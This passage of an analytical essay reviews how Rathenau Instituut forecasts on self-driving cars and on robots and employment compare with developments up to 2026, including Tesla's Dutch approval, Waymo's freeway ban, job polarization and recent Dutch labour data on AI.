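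RDW classes the system as driver assistance, despite its name, and holds the driver responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once, and sensors check that they are watching the road. RDW also mentions approvals for BMW and Ford systems that allow hands-off driving on motorways. Its explanation of the Tesla approval covers the driver's attention but not communication with other cars or the road. This suggests that such communication, which the institute wanted as a condition for robot cars, played little part in the decision, although Tesla's system still needs a driver and so is not yet fully a robot car.

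The approval was controversial. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers considered misleading. Infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had also analysed data from cars driven in Europe and collected data of its own. This addresses the suspicion that it relied on Tesla alone, but doesn't explain how much weight it gave Tesla's figures. *Converging roads* had considered it an advantage that a country without a large car industry could test and certify vehicles fairly independently, but had not discussed what happens when the manufacturer supplies part of the evidence.

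RDW later approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which describes the system better. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states might vote on wider approval on 15 December. Pitane Blue's *FSD komt naar deelautovloot* (2026) reports that the Dutch car-sharing company MyWheels planned to add at least fifty Teslas with the system to its fleet during 2026, but no driverless ones.

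Systems like this make an older warning by Royakkers and van Est more pressing. They wrote that drivers who rely on assistance become less alert and lose skill, so they may be least prepared when they suddenly have to take over. They suggested making practice with such systems compulsory for getting a licence. RDW relies instead on monitoring drivers, which may keep their eyes on the road but doesn't give them practice in driving. It argues that this monitoring makes Tesla's system safer than other assistance systems.

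Elsewhere, driverless cars were carrying passengers. In Zagreb, Pony.ai and Verne were testing robotaxis with no safety operator on board. According to Engineers Online's *Robotaxi rijdt zonder bestuurder door Zagreb* (2026), the cars rely on an on-board computer, sensors that cover every direction and backup safety systems, and there is little independent data on how well they perform. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was operating in 13 areas of the United States.

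California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, which the state's motor vehicle department called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country. It had previously allowed freeway driving in five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

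In their 2015 review, Royakkers and van Est cited scientists who expected the reverse. These scientists thought that by about 2020 cars would drive themselves on motorways, with the help of communication between cars, while the driver read a book or had breakfast. City traffic would remain too complex. In 2026 a Dutch driver using Tesla's system was still not allowed to read a newspaper, while passengers in several American cities rode without a driver.

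The incidents also give the cooperative design some support. A road authority usually knows where its roadworks are, and a car that received this information might have avoided them, provided that somebody kept the data up to date. The same incidents weaken the popular argument that machines would prevent all the accidents in which human error plays a part, which the review puts at more than 90% of the total, because machines also make mistakes. The review reports that two of the most promising assistance systems, one that keeps a safe distance and one that warns of collisions, could together affect at most 5.7% of injury accidents on motorways.

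The institute's doubts about congestion have also found some support, though for a different reason. Robotaxis may add to traffic unless cities manage it carefully, according to Engineers Online's *Robotaxi vraagt om nieuwe inrichting van de stad* (2026), an article on research at the Swiss university EPFL. Researchers in Berlin had once hoped that driverless taxis, combined with public transport, would let their city manage with a tenth of its cars. The concern in the article is how to fit fleets of taxis into a city without putting pressure on public transport and public space, a problem that motorway convoys would not solve.

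Van Est and colleagues quoted two forecasts in 2014. Google thought autonomous cars would be on the roads in 2020, while the Dutch research organisation TNO expected them in about 25 years, or around 2039. Neither forecast, as quoted, specified how many cars, where, or whether people could buy one. If a taxi service in selected cities counts, TNO was at least thirteen years too pessimistic and Google was at most six years too early. If the car must be one that a Dutch family can buy and leave to drive itself, Google was wrong and TNO may still be right. The carmakers' forecast, which *Converging roads* put at ten to fifteen years from 2015, runs until 2030.

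## Whether smart machines destroy jobs: Working on the Robot Society

The 2012 book had left out factory robots and the old fear of mass unemployment. In September 2014 Asscher, the minister of social affairs, took that fear seriously in a speech. The social affairs committee of the Dutch lower house then asked the institute what scientists knew about how technology had affected employment in the past, how it might do so in the future, and what policy could do.

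Van Est and Kool responded with *Working on the Robot Society* (2015), a report they edited and partly wrote. In the three to four months they had, they and colleagues from TNO and the Foundation for the History of Technology reviewed recent, much-cited literature and interviewed experts, partly to check that they had not missed important work. They also went through 82 media articles to see which questions and policies came up in the public debate. Relying on much-cited work is sensible when time is short, but citations take years to accumulate, so such a review probably covers the past better than it covers machines that have only just appeared.

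### More output or fewer workers

Van Est and Kool start from two opposing visions of how higher productivity affects demand. In the optimistic one, new technology makes workers more productive, products become cheaper, people buy more of them, and companies hire. In the pessimistic one, machines replace workers, who then have less to spend, so sales and profits shrink too.

A small calculation, which is not in van Est and Kool's report, makes the difference clearer. Employment equals output divided by output per worker. Suppose 100 workers each make one chair a day, and new machines raise that by 25%, to 1.25 chairs. The factory then needs only 80 workers to make 100 chairs (100 ÷ 1.25 = 80). All 100 workers keep their jobs only if sales also rise by 25%, to 125 chairs a day. If wages are the only cost and the factory passes on the whole saving, each chair becomes 20% cheaper, and 125 chairs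 bring in as much money as 100 did before. All 100 workers therefore keep their jobs if customers spend the same total amount on chairs as before. If customers spend some of that money on haircuts instead, the factory employs fewer people and hairdressers employ more.

According to van Est and Kool, economists long agreed that this second route worked quickly. They thought technology eliminates jobs in the very short term, but new ones appear within one or two years as the savings flow back into the economy. Since 2010 that consensus had begun to weaken. Lawrence Summers feared that consumers would not spend enough, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee doubted that new jobs could appear as fast as machines removed old ones. Others, such as Miller and Atkinson, thought the pessimists overestimated the speed of the technology.

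### Why the middle shrank

On the recent past, van Est and Kool found more agreement. Most of the research they reviewed uses the routine model, which the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed in 2003. In this model, computers replace tasks that people can write down as rules, whatever level of schooling the tasks require. It divides work into four types:

- Routine manual work involves repeating physical actions. Machines have been taking it over since the Industrial Revolution.
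- Routine cognitive work includes bookkeeping and other administration. Computers have increasingly done it since the 1980s.
- Non-routine cognitive work includes management and science. Here computers mostly help people.
- Non-routine manual work includes bricklaying and hairdressing, which machines find awkward.

People with a mid-level education do much of the routine cognitive work, so the model predicts job polarization, in which the share of middle-skilled jobs falls while the shares of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs rise. An older theory, that technology favours the better educated, could not explain why low-skilled work was also growing.

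Computers could take over office work partly because companies had reorganised it first. Van Est and Kool call this digital Taylorism, after the engineer Frederick Taylor, whose followers split factory work into simple steps. A call centre that gives its telemarketers a script has written their work down as rules. It can then move the work to a country with lower wages, and later hand it to a computer. How easily a job can be moved or automated depends on more than the education it requires. A hospital can send a radiologist's work abroad more easily than a paediatrician's, because the radiologist has less direct contact with patients.

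Goos, Manning and Salomons found polarization throughout Europe between 1993 and 2010 and considered technology by far the most important cause. The evidence for the Netherlands was less clear. Their figures showed a fairly modest pattern there, while Fernández-Macías counted the country among the more polarized ones, partly because deregulation had led to more flexible contracts for low-skilled workers and so to some of the growth at the bottom of the labour market.

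The timing also raises doubts about computers as the main explanation, though they may have sped up a change that was under way before offices had them. Van Est and Kool cite American research that found demand for middle-skilled work had been declining since the 1950s. Pot (2015), in *Omgaan met robotisering en digitalisering* ("Dealing with robotisation and digitalisation"), reports that in the Netherlands, too, the higher job levels grew at the expense of the middle between 1960 and 1999, while the lower levels hardly shrank.

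### Half of all jobs

The public debate was mostly about a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, of the University of Oxford, who estimated that 47% of employment in the United States was highly susceptible to automation over the next two decades. The Brussels think tank Bruegel applied their method to Europe and estimated 49.5% for the Netherlands.

Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could do 47% of American jobs. In chapter 5, Kool misstates this as 47% of the 702 types of jobs they examined, which is a different measure because an occupation counts as one type whether it has a thousand workers or a million. Other chapters correctly refer to nearly half of all jobs, but the introduction turns the estimate into a prediction that computers "will" take these jobs over.

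Van Est and Kool thought such figures incomplete. Whether a company replaces a worker also depends on what the machine costs, what the law allows and what people find acceptable, as with robots in care. The figures also leave out new jobs and do not show how technology changes the way work is organised or who receives the gains. Still, van Est and Kool valued the study for warning that highly educated people were vulnerable too.

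The cabinet had raised a similar objection in a 2014 letter to parliament, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, Economische Zaken*. It pointed out that robots had helped Philips keep its shaver production in Drachten, and that a car factory full of robots had hired about 1,000 extra people after BMW chose it to build Minis. These examples show that automation can help a country win or keep a factory, but BMW would otherwise have employed people somewhere else, so they don't show that automation creates jobs overall.

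Van Est and Kool also thought the media coverage was too narrow. Of the 82 articles, 44 dealt with whether robots would destroy or create jobs, eight with the social side of the technology, such as ethics and regulation, and seven with the organisation of work. The researchers admit that the focus on jobs is unsurprising, because they had selected articles about robots and labour. But such articles could easily have discussed working conditions or the law, so the low counts for the other two topics are better evidence of narrow coverage.

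### A society to work towards

Van Est and Kool proposed "robot society" as a rallying idea. After the Rathenau committee's report of 1979, politicians had used the term "information society" to free up money and energy for computers. Van Est and Kool wanted the new term to do the same for robots, and to remind people that they could shape the technology as they wished.

Van Est and Kool's policy options cover innovation, training and the sharing of prosperity. The Dutch state invested in canals, roads and railways in the nineteenth century even though its finances were poor, and they asked whether the country was now investing enough in digital technology. They wanted more retraining, and schools that teach children to work with new information, communicate and keep learning. To share the gains more widely, the government could improve people's digital skills, regulate platforms such as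 Uber, and protect the income, working hours and privacy of people who work through them. Sabine Pfeiffer, one of the experts they interviewed, wondered whether a platform's software could enforce a maximum working day, as systems in lorries already do.

Retraining workers is difficult. Bas ter Weel, an economist at the government's economic policy bureau CPB, told the researchers that some people with a mid-level vocational education are "stuck" where they are. A 45-year-old who has always worked for the same employer has little chance of finding a new job and little incentive to retrain. New skills enter the Dutch workforce mainly through young people starting work.

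Van Est and Kool said they had not investigated whether any of these options would work, so the list offers possibilities rather than recommendations. The list, in the final chapter, also omits the most divisive choices, such as a basic income, which several of the media articles proposed.

### Replies from parliament, unions' allies and the cabinet

When the committee questioned experts on 7 September 2015, Yuri van Geest of Singularity University forecast that half of all paid jobs would disappear within twenty years, according to the transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een hoorzitting* (2015). He thought it would probably be more, because robots would start to build robots and because blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, would replace work at banks, insurers and notaries. He also expected many new jobs, but wanted a basic income for people who could not keep up. His opening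 statement contained no calculation to support the figure.

Erik Stam, an economist from Utrecht, said that the middle was shrinking less in the Netherlands than in the United States or Britain, and that the shrinking was not inevitable. He saw opportunities in crafts and in local services that use information technology. Floyd Sijmons, who had founded the Dutch branch of the cleaning platform Helpling, argued that platforms create work, because 89% of his new customers had never had a cleaner before. That figure covers only his own customers, so it doesn't show how much the whole market grew. Some of the new paid jobs may also have replaced cleaning that households used to do themselves.

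Pot, a professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, objected in his position paper for the hearing that the institute had paid almost no attention to unions, employers and the relations between them. He cited a 1911 dissertation by the engineer Theo van der Waerden on how the division of labour eroded craftsmanship. Van der Waerden welcomed the new machines but wanted workers to have a say in pace, hours and pay. Much of this later became part of collective agreements. Pot concluded that who wins and who loses depends less on the technology than on how people organise work.

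The objection is largely right about the policy options, which hardly mention unions, although van Est and Kool do name the weakening of unions as a cause of inequality. Pot also quoted with approval their statement that the use of machines depends on how work is organised. That premise is right, but they did not go on to consider the people who negotiate over how work is organised. Pot also warned that constant appeals to education distract from the fact that people learn mostly on the job.

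In December 2015 the WRR, an independent council that advises the government, published *Mastering the robot*. The council thought it unlikely that half of all jobs would disappear in two decades, and called for machines that complement workers and are developed with the people who would have to use them. Kool and van Est had contributed to the study, so its judgement was not entirely separate from theirs. It goes further than their own report by giving companies and engineers a goal for designing machines.

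The cabinet had by then replied to parliament in the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015), dated 30 November. Asscher wrote that the government had made grateful use of the institute's report when it drew up its questions for the SER, the council in which employers, unions and independent experts advise the government. The cabinet asked the SER to consider different versions of the "robot society" and the part that unions and employers could play in each, and postponed its official response until the SER had answered. The institute's influence is therefore clearer in the questions to the SER than in policy, because the measures Asscher listed, such as retraining schemes and an action plan for smart industry, were already in progress.

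The SER gave its advice in 2016. Two years later the Rathenau Instituut studied the choices companies make when they automate the workplace, which was closer to what Pot had wanted. In May 2025 the SER issued further advice, on AI, after the cabinet had asked about productivity, the quality of work, employment and income inequality. Van Est and Kool had wanted to add much the same subjects to the debate about job numbers.

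### Dutch jobs in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of large changes have also returned. In 2025 the World Economic Forum predicted that within five years people would do only a third of the work in the Netherlands. Anna Salomons, one of the economists behind the research on polarization, told Computer Weekly that such predictions are hard to make and that this one relied on a survey of large employers, which often adopt technology earlier than small ones.

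So far there is no sign of mass unemployment. PwC's *Minder banen voor jongeren* ("Fewer jobs for young people") reports that unemployment among people between 30 and 60 stayed at around 2 to 3% up to 2025, ten years into van Geest's twenty-year period. This is evidence against a collapse in employment, but it doesn't show that few jobs disappeared, because people may have found others. It also doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what computers could do.

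Young people are doing less well. According to Statistics Netherlands' *No further increase in young people in paid work* (2025), 77.7% of people aged 15 to 26 had paid work in 2024, down from 77.9% a year earlier. The number who were neither working nor studying rose from 99,000 in 2021 to 126,000 in 2024. AI can explain at most part of this. Among young people who had left education, the share in work was already falling in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in November of that year.

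A comparison between occupations is more informative. Levels and Schokker (2026), in *AI vraagt om herziening van expertiseontwikkeling* ("AI calls for a rethink of how people develop expertise"), cite Dutch research by Groenewegen and colleagues suggesting that employment has fallen among young people in occupations exposed to AI. Levels and Schokker add that Salomons and van den Berge are not convinced. Ton Wilthagen, a professor of labour markets, told the broadcaster EO that employers were also hiring less because of high wage costs and global economic uncertainty.

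PwC's *The Great Divergence* (2026), by contrast, found that the Dutch companies most exposed to AI increased their staff by 52%, and the least exposed by 36%. The figures show that exposure to AI and growth can go together, but not that AI created the jobs, because the most exposed companies may have been growing for other reasons. Entry-level jobs that require more senior skills grew by 35% after 2019, while other entry-level jobs declined.

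The effects of AI vary widely between organisations. *AI in de praktijk* ("AI in practice"; De Geit, Bax and van der Torre, 2026) reports on 17 interviews at four Dutch organisations. The online printing company HelloPrint let AI answer customers' chats and emails and needed about 80% fewer staff for this work. If the number of questions stayed the same, each remaining employee handled five times as many, so by the earlier calculation customers would have to ask five times as many questions to save the jobs. The remaining work was more varied, more difficult and more mentally demanding. At Dutch customs and the IT company LINKIT, AI seemed to save only a little time on searching and writing. The insurer a.s.r. tried to predict customer satisfaction from transcripts of telephone calls, but stopped when its best prototype was right 74% of the time, short of the insurer's 80% target.

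Four organisations cannot represent the Dutch economy, but they help explain why large gains in one department barely appear in national figures. *Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op* (2026), an article on the missing "macro miracle", cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 70% of the companies used AI, and more than 80% of those had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. AI improved so much during those years that results for the whole period are weak evidence of what the latest systems will do.

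None of these figures shows whether the middle of the Dutch labour market is still shrinking. To find out, researchers would have to compare employment at different wage levels before and after AI came into wide use. The jobs that Levels and Schokker consider most at risk include administrative work for people with a vocational education, but also first jobs for graduates at law and accountancy firms, media companies and banks. This suggests a different pattern from the one in 2015, and experience may come to matter more than level of education.

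### Work that nobody can write down as rules

Van Est and Kool expected three kinds of task to remain very difficult for computers in the coming years: solving unstructured problems, working with new information, and doing non-routine physical work. They took this from Levy and Murnane, two of the economists behind the routine model. They also expected that work with a personal side would partly remain.

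For the first two, the expectation lasted about seven years. AI now writes software, translates, analyses contracts and answers questions that are new to it. In a study by TNO (2025), the law firm Deloitte Legal estimated that AI saved it 40 to 50% of the time it spent analysing contracts. Levels and Schokker write that AI affects highly skilled workers and non-routine tasks, whereas robots had mainly replaced low-skilled routine work.

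The mistake, as with housework, was to assume that somebody must write a task down as rules before a machine can do it. Language models learn from examples instead, and the robot Leo in the 2012 book had already learned to walk without such rules. Van Est and Kool hedged somewhat by writing that automation could affect every level of education, but their advice on schools still relied on the old boundary, listing creativity and working with new information among the skills that set people apart from computers.

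The expectation about physical work has held up better. AI "has no arms and legs", as Wilthagen put it, and the Netherlands has large care and construction sectors. Dutch workers seem to see the change too. In Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026), 41% thought AI could do part of their job and 4% all of it, and people with higher education were more likely than average to think so. The survey measures only beliefs, but the routine model would have led workers to expect the opposite pattern.

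Levels and Schokker argue that people must still check AI's work in many occupations, because language models invent facts and reason in ways that are hard to follow. The research they cite for this is from 2019 and 2023, which is old for such a fast-changing technology. Their point about learning is stronger. In an experiment they cite, experienced recruiters did better with an inaccurate AI they had to check than with an accurate one they followed more or less blindly. The WRR's ideal of machines that complement people therefore requires people who stay alert and know the work well enough to notice errors.

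Beginners usually gain that knowledge by starting with simple tasks and gradually taking on harder ones. If companies give the simple tasks to AI and hire fewer beginners, they save money now but may later lack people who can judge the AI's work. Levels and Schokker suggest longer training, more practical placements and periods in which students work without AI. *AI-gebruik blijft stijgen, begeleiding blijft achter* (2026), a survey by the Dutch employment agency UWV, found that employers also expect AI to have a strong effect on training and skills, but that their guidance for staff has so far lagged behind their use of AI.
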